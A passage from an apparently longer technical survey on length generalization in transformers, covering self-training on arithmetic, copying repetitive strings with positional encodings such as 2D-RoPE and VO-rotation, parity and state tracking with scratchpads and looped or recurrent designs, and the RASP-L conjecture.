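After the last round of self-improvement, a model that adds 100-digit numbers has also trained on 100-digit sums, so its accuracy at that length is no longer length generalization in the strict sense. But the model generated the labels for those sums itself, and it had to extrapolate by at least one digit in each earlier round to extend its training range.

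One could test whether the final model can extrapolate further by freezing its weights after the last round and measuring its accuracy at increasing lengths. The control would be a second model trained from the start on correct answers up to the same final length. If both models fail at the same length, the loop has only extended the training range, but if the self-trained model keeps working at greater lengths than the control, the loop has also improved extrapolation.

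Lee and colleagues did much of the first part. After each round of training on copying and reversed addition, they counted how many lengths beyond the training range the model could handle with over 99% accuracy. This margin grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds, so the models extrapolated further as training went on. The training length also grew by one per round, so the margin may have stayed a roughly fixed proportion of it. Only the control would show whether self-training did better than training on correct answers over the same range.

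A growing margin also allows larger steps. If the margin were always 10% of the training length, a model could get from 16 to 100 digits in about 20 rounds instead of 84. Lee and colleagues sped up copying and addition by training on every length that the model already handled with over 99% accuracy. They identified these lengths using correct answers, which would not normally be available. In multiplication, a faster schedule let the model reach 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41.

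They also tested sums with long chains of carries, which random numbers rarely produce. The models had first trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. With reversed digits, accuracy was near perfect even when a carry passed through all 20 columns of a sum. With digits in the usual order, it fell to 80%.

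## Copying long and repetitive strings

In 2026, leading language models could copy random strings of letters almost perfectly but often failed on repetitive strings of the same length. This is probably because a model can find the next symbol by searching the input for the stretch it has just written, and in a repetitive string that stretch occurs in many places. Encodings that make it easier to copy by position have let small networks copy strings hundreds of times longer than those in training.

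### Copying by index and copying by context

The index method copies each symbol from the same position in the input, so the 58th symbol of the output is the 58th symbol of the input. It works for every string. The context method finds where the last few symbols of the output appear in the input and copies the symbol that comes next. Transformers often learn attention heads that work this way, called induction heads.

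The context method can go wrong when the stretch it searches for occurs more than once. Suppose it matches the last two symbols while copying *abcabd*:

| Written so far | Last two symbols | What follows them in the input | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | ab | c or d | c |
| abc | bc | a | a |
| abca | ca | b | b |
| abcab | ab | c or d | d |
| abcabd | bd | the end | stop |

If the method always uses the earlier match, it writes *c* in the fourth row and repeats *abc* forever. If it always uses the later match, it writes *d* in the first row and stops at *abd*. Matching three symbols would be enough here, because only the second *ab* follows a *c*. But a longer context hardly helps with a string such as *aaaaaa*, because every stretch looks the same and the only difficulty is determining when to stop.

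Repeats are harder to avoid in strings that use few distinct symbols. A binary string of 1,000 symbols contains 992 nine-symbol stretches, but only 512 distinct ones are possible, so some must occur more than once.

The index method has the same difficulty as long addition, because the distance to the correct symbol grows with the length of the string. The context method doesn't depend on this distance, so it can generalize to longer strings more easily, as long as they contain no confusing repeats.

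### Random strings favour context

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, construct a two-layer transformer that copies by matching the last $n$ symbols. It makes errors only if some stretch of $n$ symbols repeats. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, they show that

$$P(\text{error})<L^2D^{-n}.$$

For a 1,000-letter string that uses a 26-letter alphabet, matching five letters keeps the error probability below 8.4%. A similar guarantee requires matching 24 symbols if the alphabet has only two.

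They then trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The best encoding was Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others have no positional encoding. Models with this encoding copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 tokens, 20 times the training length.

To find out which method this model had learned, Jelassi and colleagues repeated stretches of letters within the test strings, usually with a different letter after each occurrence. Repeats of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five, so the model was apparently matching about five letters. This method worked at much greater lengths than those in training, but it is wrong for strings with longer repeats. The problem could not have shown up in training, because both methods nearly always give the same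 answer on short random strings.

Even so, the context method gives transformers an advantage over recurrent models, which must hold the whole string in a state of fixed size. In the same experiment, the accuracy of two recurrent architectures, LSTM and Mamba, fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens. A pretrained transformer with 410 million parameters was also better than a pretrained Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a phone number in lists of 70 or more entries.

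### Leading models on repetitive strings

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on copying strings that all fitted easily into the models' context windows.

| Test | Material | Lengths | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive strings | two symbols, built from copies of copies | 128 to 4,095 symbols, in five ranges | 50 per range |
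| Unbalanced strings | 95% *a*, 5% *b* | the same five ranges | 50 per range |
| List conversion | periodic measurements, to rewrite as a Python list | 200, 300, 400 or 500 numbers | 50 per length |

A recursive string starts with one random symbol. Each round appends another random symbol and then a copy of the string so far. For example, 0 can become 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. In the last string, 010 occurs five times. A 0 follows two of these occurrences, a 1 follows two others, and the fifth is at the end of the string.

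All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. This drop alone is little evidence about the method, because exact match requires every symbol to be correct, and longer strings have more symbols to get wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets half of all 1,000-symbol strings right will get only about 6% of 4,000-symbol strings right.

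A further test is more informative because it kept the string length at 1,000. Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols to fill the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. With blocks of four, a 2% flip rate leaves 92% of the blocks intact, and a 25% rate leaves 32%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all became less accurate as more blocks stayed intact, for every block length. The context method would produce this result. At a flip rate of 2%, the string has about 20 exceptions to its pattern, and the symbols just before an exception usually match those before a regular symbol.

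In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with ordinary letters. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly. They sometimes wrote far too much or stopped early when the string contained long runs of the same letter or only one letter throughout. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 43 of the 250 strings with long runs and 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, but it always answered when the letters were random.

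Tokenization slightly complicates the comparison. A model may receive 300 copies of *b* as 75 tokens of four letters each, but it still has to reproduce the right number of identical tokens.

Both groups chose strings that make context matching unreliable, so these scores don't measure how often models miscopy ordinary text. The scores also can't establish that the models failed to generalize to longer lengths. Companies don't publish their commercial models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a 2,000-symbol copying task is longer than those in training. Most of the tests ran with reasoning switched off or set low, although Guo and colleagues also tried medium reasoning with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

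A model with a code tool doesn't have to copy a string itself if the string is already in a file, since a short program can copy it exactly. If the string is only in the prompt, the model still has to copy it into the program.

### What training produces

A single-layer transformer cannot use the index method. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five symbols if its positional encoding depends only on the distance between tokens, as in RoPE and ALiBi, or if it has no positional encoding. The distance back to the token being copied depends on the length of the string, and a single layer cannot first compute the length and then use it.

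Two transformer layers are enough to copy long and repetitive strings. The first layer can record each token's distance from a fixed marker, such as the line break before the output, and the second can use these distances to find the matching position. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy perfectly up to a length that depends on how large its weights may be. Commercial models have many more layers, so a lack of expressivity doesn't explain their copying failures.

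Small networks trained on random binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with both symbols equally likely, copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common than the other. Networks trained on unbalanced strings copied every type of string almost perfectly within the training lengths, but those with ordinary encodings still failed on longer strings. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on unbalanced strings didn't fix its copying failures either.

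Wen and colleagues also examined the attention of a two-layer RoPE model. Its first layer attended partly to the markers around the strings, as the index method requires, and partly to tokens at fixed distances, as in an induction head. When the model miscopied a string of 100 symbols, the second layer attended to the right symbol but also to wrong ones spaced at regular intervals nearby. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers stopped.

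This suggests that the model mixed the two methods, which would explain why both length and repetition cause errors. However, attention patterns show only where a model gathers information, not which part of that information determines the output. Commercial models may use the same mixture, but this is an inference from their similar errors.

Nor do repetitive training strings guarantee the index method. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer networks on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Only a tenth of these were random. Another tenth repeated a single letter, and the rest consisted of runs of varying length. Just below the maximum training length, the networks got the following shares right, averaged over three seeds:

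| Encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Absolute (waves) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |

All of these strings were within the training support, so unfamiliar lengths or patterns cannot explain the errors. Hard-ALiBi copied random letters perfectly, as in the earlier experiment, but failed on most of the repetitive strings. RoPE averaged 25.7%, with large differences between seeds.

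Rounding may explain some failures on strings of one repeated letter. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one may change nothing. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Similarly, if a network adds up its attention weights one token at a time, then after enough identical letters, one more no longer changes any of the network's internal values.

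A network that correctly writes another letter at that point will keep writing it, because it can't detect that the copy is complete. Guo and colleagues prove this for NoPE and for some versions of ALiBi and Hard-ALiBi, however wide the network is. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, and it assumes a particular order of addition that real systems don't have to follow. Separate theoretical work, based on the programming language C-RASP, also predicts that copying is hard when strings contain repeats.

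### Giving each token a row and a column

The index method may fail because the distance changes with the length of the string. A different way of numbering tokens can keep that distance constant. Wen and colleagues developed 2D-RoPE, which treats text as a grid. Each token gets a row number, which goes up by one after every line break, and a column number, which counts tokens from the start of the line. 2D-RoPE rotates half of the numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the row number, and the other half by angles proportional to the column number.

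Take a model that has copied the first two symbols of 011:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 0 | 1 | 1 | line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 0 | 1 | | |

The latest token is in row 1, column 3, and the symbol to copy next is in row 0, column 4. The next symbol is always one row up and one column to the right of the latest token, whether the string has three symbols or 3,000. Position coupling solves the same problem for arithmetic addition, but its designer has to label the digits, whereas line breaks are already in the text.

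With this encoding, one-layer networks trained on unbalanced strings of 1 to 100 symbols copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the maximum training length, and 12-layer networks did so at up to 100 times. Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the one-layer network with the lowest training loss copies strings far longer than those in training. This is stronger than proving that such a network exists, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training finds the one with the lowest loss.

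The gains were smaller in language models. Wen and colleagues pretrained models on ordinary text with each encoding and then fine-tuned them on unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. Exact-match accuracy on unbalanced strings was:

| Model | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, RoPE | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 350 million parameters, 2D-RoPE | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
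| 1.4 billion parameters, RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The 2D-RoPE models also did better on recursive strings, which were not in the fine-tuning data. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures, 87.3% and 1.8%, for the largest model at 8,000 symbols. On common-sense questions, models with the two encodings scored about the same. The larger models scored 46.8 with 2D-RoPE and 45.9 with RoPE, and the smaller ones scored 40.4 and 41.4.

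Wen and colleagues also report that their small 2D-RoPE models outperformed the commercial models at copying. That comparison favours the 2D-RoPE models, which were fine-tuned on 200,000 examples of the task. Comparing them with RoPE models fine-tuned on the same data is fairer.

2D-RoPE depends on a line break between the input and the copy. With an asterisk instead, both strings were on the same row, and 2D-RoPE generalized hardly better than ordinary RoPE. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns from the text when to start a new row, still generalized to longer strings with the asterisk.

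Passages with several lines could bring the original problem back, because the number of rows between a line and its copy would again depend on the length of the input. In a copy of a ten-line passage, for example, each line would be at least ten rows below its source.

### Storing positions as remainders

Guo and colleagues introduced VO-rotation, which changes the values instead of the queries and keys. RoPE and ALiBi change only the attention weights. In a string of identical letters, every letter initially has the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output of a head that attends to the letters contains no information about their positions. VO-rotation rotates each value by an angle that depends on the distance between its token and the token attending to it. When a head attends to the marker at the start of a string, its output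 therefore encodes how far away the marker is.

The trained networks had two layers. In the first, four heads used rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, so each could represent the distance from the marker as a remainder. For the 100th symbol, the remainders are 0, 2, 1 and 9. To copy the next symbol, the second layer can search the input for the token with remainders 1, 3, 2 and 10, regardless of which letters the string contains. If the string has only 100 symbols, that token is the end marker, and the network stops.

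This smaller network, trained on the same mixture of strings as the networks in the comparison above, had perfect accuracy at every tested length up to 2,000 letters. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, its accuracy averaged 98.0% on random strings, 99.6% on strings with runs and 99.8% on single-letter strings.

The four remainders repeat after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 tokens, so the 5,006th token has the same remainders as the first. At 5,008 letters, the next length tested, accuracy dropped to 0.35% on random strings and 25.0% on strings with runs. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to copy by index, since they failed almost exactly where two positions became indistinguishable. On single-letter strings, two of the three networks still got 73% and 91% right at that length, because confusing two identical letters doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues tested the method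 only on synthetic copying and leave open how it would affect tasks that depend on the meaning of the values.

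## Parity and state tracking, with and without written steps

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Recurrent networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits can do this for strings of 500, while transformers trained the same way do little better than guessing. A transformer that answers directly tends to learn to count the ones, which fails for counts that did not occur in training. Transformers generalize much better if they write down the running answer in a suitable format, or pass it from one token to the next inside the network.

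Parity is the simplest state-tracking task. The state is a single bit that starts at 0, for even. Each 1 in the string flips it, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. In general, a state-tracking task has a fixed rule $\delta$ that produces the new state from the old state and the latest token:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t).$$

With a finite number of states, such a system is a finite automaton.

### Sensitivity to single bits

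The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any one of its bits makes the parity even, since 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010 all have an even number of ones.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect this property to the difficulty of training. They use a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$:

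$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For strings of 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. Majority, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, has an average of about 8, because a single flip matters only when the count is as close as possible. Its sensitivity grows with the square root of the length.

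Attention that averages over $n$ tokens gives each a weight of about $1/n$, so flipping one bit of a long string barely changes the average. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this change until it reverses the answer. It can use large weights or layer normalization, which magnifies differences when the numbers in a vector are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for fixed weights, computing parity requires this magnification to keep growing with string length. Their bound requires no such growth on average for computing the majority or outputting the first bit.

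A network that magnifies small changes in its input also magnifies small changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this by shifting all the weights $\theta$ of a network $T$ by a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ and taking the mean squared change in the output:

$$L_{\rho,n}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

If the network answers +1 or −1, this change is at least about $as_n/n$ on very long strings, however small $\rho$ is. For majority, $as_n/n$ approaches zero. For parity it is 1, the same change as if every output had dropped to 0, halfway between the two answers. Almost any small change to weights that compute parity on long strings therefore makes the network compute something else. Such weights lie at a sharp minimum, a point where the loss is low only within a very small region. Weights that are accurate enough to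 compute parity on 20 bits can be too inaccurate for 200.

The theorem proves that the minima are sharp, but not that training cannot reach them. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness rose with the training length for parity and hardly changed for majority, as the theory predicts. They also cite a transformer that David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed in 2022, which can compute parity using layer normalization. Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn this solution through training, so the obstacle is learnability rather than expressivity. The theory covers only binary functions on uniformly random strings, as Altabaa and colleagues note in their comparison of such theories.

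### Parallel shortcuts

A transformer could track a state over $T$ tokens by using one layer per token, but it usually has far fewer layers than tokens. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how such shallow networks can simulate an automaton. They call a solution with far fewer layers than tokens a shortcut. Such a shortcut can be correct for every string of the length it was built for, unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections.

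One shortcut combines instructions instead of states. In 1011, each 1 means "flip" and each 0 means "keep". The first pair, 10, combines into one flip, and the second pair, 11, combines into a keep because two flips cancel out. Combining these results gives one flip, so the parity is odd. Each round halves the number of instructions, so four bits take two rounds and 1,024 bits take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton.

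Parity has an even shallower shortcut that uses a single layer. Attention adds up the bits of 1011 to get 3, and the feed-forward network maps 3 to "odd". A fixed number of layers is also enough for many other automata, namely those built from simple memory units and counters that wrap around. But tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five items needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

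These proofs provide a different network for each length, and in the general construction with a fixed number of layers, the feed-forward part gets wider in proportion to $T$. In the counting shortcut, for example, the feed-forward network has to map a count of 0 ones to "even", 1 to "odd", 2 to "even" and so on. If no training string has more than 20 ones, no example determines the output for 21. The step-by-step solution instead keeps a one-bit state, which has the same two possible values at any length.

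Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, and that these shortcuts fail on unseen lengths. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* had already reported signs of counting in fine-tuned language models. In one experiment, every string had 30 bits, with 10 to 20 ones in training strings and 1 to 30 in test strings. The models got every string right within the trained range of counts but did no better than guessing outside it.

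Outside the trained range, the models tended to give one fixed answer when the string had clearly more ones than zeros, and the opposite answer when it had clearly more zeros. Accuracy therefore alternated between 0% and nearly 100% with each additional one. A network that tracked the state should not fail this way, because every string required the same 30 updates.

### Scratchpads for parity

Written steps should remove the need to count. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next bit of the string, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin report that the sharpness disappears with a scratchpad.

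*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, an early study, found that neither larger models nor fine-tuning on scratchpads solved length generalization on parity. Models fine-tuned on strings of 10 to 21 bits made mistakes on longer strings, even in early scratchpad steps that they wrote correctly for shorter strings.

The researchers considered several explanations. They padded the inputs and scratchpads so that every example had the same number of tokens, which ruled out stopping too early. They also arranged the padding so that the bit the model needed was always at a familiar distance. Together, these changes helped, but substantial errors remained. They concluded that the main cause was distractors, the other bits in the string that the model must ignore while it looks for the right one.

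Putting a few worked examples with written steps into a large model's prompt, without fine-tuning, made accuracy fall much less on longer problems. In a test that combined such examples with fine-tuning, a 128-billion-parameter model had a roughly constant error rate at each step. Its accuracy still declined with length, but without the abrupt rise in errors that occurred in models fine-tuned without the examples.

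Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, changed the format of the scratchpad so that the right bit is easier to find. For 1011, a plain scratchpad and theirs look like this:

| | Plain | With letters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 1 1 | a 1 b 0 c 1 d 1 |
| Written steps | 1 1 0 1 | + a − c + d − |

In the plain version, the model writes the running parity after each bit. To write the third step, it has to find the third bit of the input, so it faces the same growing distances as in copying by index.

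In the second version, a letter marks each bit, as index hints do in addition problems. A plus sign means the number of ones so far is even, and a minus sign means it is odd. The model starts with a plus sign, writes the letter of the first 1, which is *a*, and switches to a minus sign. Then it finds the next 1 after *a* in the input and writes that bit's letter, *c*. The zeros never appear in the scratchpad, so the sign changes at every step. The model can find its place by matching letters, without keeping count of the bits it has processed.

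Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this format, with 20 runs for each training length, and tested them on strings of 50 bits. Some runs trained on up to 30 bits were perfect, as were most runs with training lengths above 35 and all runs at 45. Without a scratchpad, no run generalized to longer strings. The scratchpad clearly helps, but 50 bits is only 11% longer than the training length at which every run succeeded.

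A scratchpad can also make a task harder. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence. Models that answered directly generalized well to longer sequences, but models that first had to write each symbol's count, in ascending order, did much worse. Attention can compare frequencies without turning them into exact numbers, so the scratchpad added a difficult step that the task did not require. This fits Zhou and colleagues' conjecture that transformers extrapolate on tasks with short programs in RASP-L.

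### An automaton inside the network

A model that writes correct steps could still be computing each running state afresh from the input, rather than from the previous step. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility in a transformer that wrote the state after every update.

The experiments used three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first was addition modulo 60. The second, known as A5, tracked five items under rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps, and belongs to a class of tasks with no known shortcut that uses a fixed number of layers. The third was intermediate in difficulty. With written steps, the transformer learned all three, even when the sequence length was 100 times the number of layers. Looped transformers and transformers given extra blank tokens did better than an ordinary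 transformer without steps, but did not learn the longer sequences.

To check that the model had not learned a rule based only on the input, Zhang and colleagues divided the possible updates into groups and trained the model on sequences that each used updates from only one group. The test sequences mixed updates from all the groups. This tested compositional generalization, since every update was familiar but the mixtures were new. The transformer with written steps was perfect on all three tasks, while an LSTM (a recurrent network) learned the training sequences but did not generalize to the mixtures.

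Zhang and colleagues then replaced the activity of single components with activity recorded on a different input and checked whether the model wrote a different state. In the A5 task, this had the largest effect in the feed-forward networks of the last layers, where many neurons became active for one particular next state. The 60 previous states and 60 updates form 3,600 pairs, and exactly 60 of these lead to any given state. Using these pairs, the researchers could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the final layer to a state, and about 15% of them matched that state's 60 pairs perfectly. Two layers below, they could assign only 38.7%.

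This is good evidence that the network computes the rule $\delta$ from the last written state and the next update. The written state records the result of earlier updates, so the network needs to apply only one update per pass through its layers. The learned rule is close to a lookup table, though, and these results give no evidence that the model could handle an update or a state that never occurred in training.

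### Repeating the same layers

Looped transformers can perform more steps without writing anything, because they can apply the same layers more often to a longer input. They have another problem, which is that the number of loops has to suit the input. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compared four ways of choosing it during training. All models trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols, and the test inputs had 20 to 60. The figures are the average shares of completely correct outputs when each model stopped by its own rule:

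| Loops in training | Binary addition | Nested brackets | List distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% | 51.8% | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| Equal to input length | 14.3% | 34.2% | 64.5% | 43.8% |
| Input length, varied at random by up to 5 | 29.6% | 85.4% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 39.2% | 93.2% | 77.5% | 41.3% |

When the number of loops is fixed or matched to length, training requires the right answer only after exactly that many loops. The model may reach the right answer and then change it. On the bracket task, models trained with 20 loops averaged 51.8%, but would have averaged 84.6% if someone who knew the answer had chosen when to stop. Training with varied numbers of loops teaches the model to keep its answer over several loops, which almost eliminated this gap.

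In the learned version, a small added part of the network assigns a probability to each number of loops and is trained with a reward for accurate output. This version gave the best results on three tasks and reduced the differences between runs on all four. On copying, however, accuracy fell, so training had consistently settled on a procedure that generalized less well. Even the best addition models fell below 90% average accuracy beyond 30 digits.

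Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain mathematically how additional loops can first help and then hurt. Their task is to determine which points in a network of links are connected, directly or through other points. The model is a simplified transformer without softmax or feed-forward layers. Under certain symmetry conditions, its internal matrix after $t$ loops is

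$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t}-E\right).$$

The matrix $P$ describes each point and its direct neighbours, and all the entries of $E$ are equal, as if every point were connected to every other. Raising $P$ to a higher power spreads information along more links, so each loop triples the reach. Training determines $\gamma$. It is slightly below 1 if there were too few training loops to spread the information completely, because shrinking the unfinished part then reduces the training loss.

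This small correction accumulates. If a model trained with three loops keeps 99% of the information about the links after those three, it keeps about 75% after six and only 8% after eight. By that point almost nothing but $E$ remains, and the model predicts connections that don't exist. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model trained with three loops on chains of four points got chains of 16 points completely right with six loops, but not with fewer or more.

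### Passing a state from token to token

Looping over the layers repeats the computation for the whole sequence at once. The design in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead performs one update per token, as the definition of state tracking suggests. The lower part of its eight layers processes all the tokens in parallel. The upper part processes them one after another, and its final output for each token becomes part of its input for the next. The path from the first token to the last therefore grows with the sequence, although each token passes through only eight layers.

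The table compares this model with an ordinary eight-layer transformer. It shows the best of five ways of dividing the layers for each task, which slightly favours the new model, and averages over three seeds:

| Task | Trained up to | Tested at | Recurrent | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 40 bits | 256 bits | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| Track five items, one swap at a time | 32 updates | 256 updates | 97.3% | 0.9% |
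| The same | 32 updates | 512 updates | 55.7% | 0.9% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | length 39 | length 63 | 93.4% | 33.2% |
| The same, with brackets | length 40 | length 64 | 68.0% | 46.7% |

Without the connection between tokens, accuracy on parity and swaps fell to chance at twice the training length or less, so the gains on these tasks came from the recurrence. When the researchers updated the passed-on state only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99.0%, but accuracy on 64 swaps dropped from 100% to 19.6%. Four bits together either flip the parity or leave it unchanged, while four swaps can combine in many more ways.

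The same design failed when each update could be any of the 120 rearrangements of five items instead of a single swap, with accuracy close to 1 in 120. The network then has to learn far more combinations of state and update, and these models trained for only 2,000 steps. The size of the state doesn't explain the failure, because both versions have the same 120 states. Recurrence also didn't help with long addition, which requires aligning the columns, a different problem from keeping a state. After training on up to eight digits, all the models got only about 15% to 17% of the answer's symbols right at 32 digits, even when they received the correct earlier digits.

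Recurrence also slows training, because the upper layers cannot process all the tokens of a training text at once. In a timing test with four layers in each part, training steps ran more than four times as fast without the recurrent connection between tokens. Ordinary transformers train faster because they do not maintain a state that must be updated step by step.

### Comparison with recurrent networks

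Recurrent networks, which predate transformers, pass a state from token to token. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) compared them with transformers on fifteen tasks, training on sequences of length 1 to 40 and testing on lengths 41 to 500. The recurrent networks included a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, and networks with an external memory. One had a stack, from which it could read only the latest item, and another had a tape, along which it could move back and forth.

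| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.0% |
| Simple arithmetic modulo 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 24.2% |
| Follow steps around a ring | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100.0% | 52.8% |

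Each network generalized on the tasks that suited its memory. The first three tasks need only a finite number of states, and all the recurrent networks solved them. Reversing or duplicating a string requires memory that grows with the string's length, and the RNN, the LSTM and the transformer all scored between 50% and 63% on those tasks.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) repeated the fifteen tasks with stricter criteria. LSTMs and five-layer transformers were trained on lengths 1 to 40, with three seeds per task and up to six attempts to fit the training lengths. A run counted as fitted if it got at least 99% right on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if it averaged at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. For both architectures, 19 runs fitted. Of the fitted runs, 12 LSTM runs extrapolated, all on the four tasks that need only a finite state.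 No transformer run extrapolated.

The transformers therefore learned the trained lengths as well as the LSTMs did, and the two differed only on longer inputs. However, the transformers were small, with vectors of 64 numbers, used either RoPE or no positional encoding, and answered without a scratchpad. The result does not apply to transformers that write their steps, which generalized better than an LSTM in the test with mixed updates.

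He and Wu attribute the difference to the quantities a network bases its decisions on. A position or a count takes new values on longer inputs, while a parity bit does not. They tested this with their own recurrent network, which has a specially designed external memory and normally generalizes on arithmetic modulo 5. When they added the current step number as an input, every run learned to depend on it, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. On reversing and duplicating strings, runs with the same added input ignored it and remained exact. A quantity that grows with the input is thus a risk only if training leads the network to use it.

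## Predicting which tasks extrapolate from short programs

Transformers extrapolate on some tasks, such as finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, without any special encoding or scratchpad. They fail on others that look no harder, such as parity. Researchers have tried to predict which tasks will extrapolate by studying the programs that would solve them. Their main idea is that a transformer will probably extrapolate if one short program, built from operations that transformers perform easily, solves the task at every length. The most successful formal version of this idea correctly predicted 13 of 16 results in a comparison from October 2026. Always predicting failure would have been right for 10 of the 16.

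### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Some operations gather values from other positions, as attention does, and the rest change each position separately, as the feed-forward network does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each line of a program needs at most one layer.

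Zhou and colleagues, who also designed the parity scratchpad with letters, restricted RASP to operations that transformers seem to learn reliably. In their version, RASP-L, all numbers must stay small. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence.

They conjecture that a decoder-only transformer, once it is nearly perfect on its training lengths, is likely to extrapolate under three conditions:

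1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program expresses this solution.
3. The training data are so varied that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program can start with the first number, add one to the latest number at each step, and stop when it reaches the second. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could write sequences of 100 almost perfectly. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, presumably because a rule that stops after a fixed number of steps also fits that data.

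Zhou and colleagues compared three tasks that have short RASP-L programs with three that do not:

| Task | Short program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | near perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeats | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
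| Copy a string of two symbols | no | complete failure |
| Add two numbers | no | about 0% |
| Parity | no | about 0% |

The models used learned absolute positions, which usually extrapolate poorly. But Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training text and shifted them at random, so every position occurred in training.

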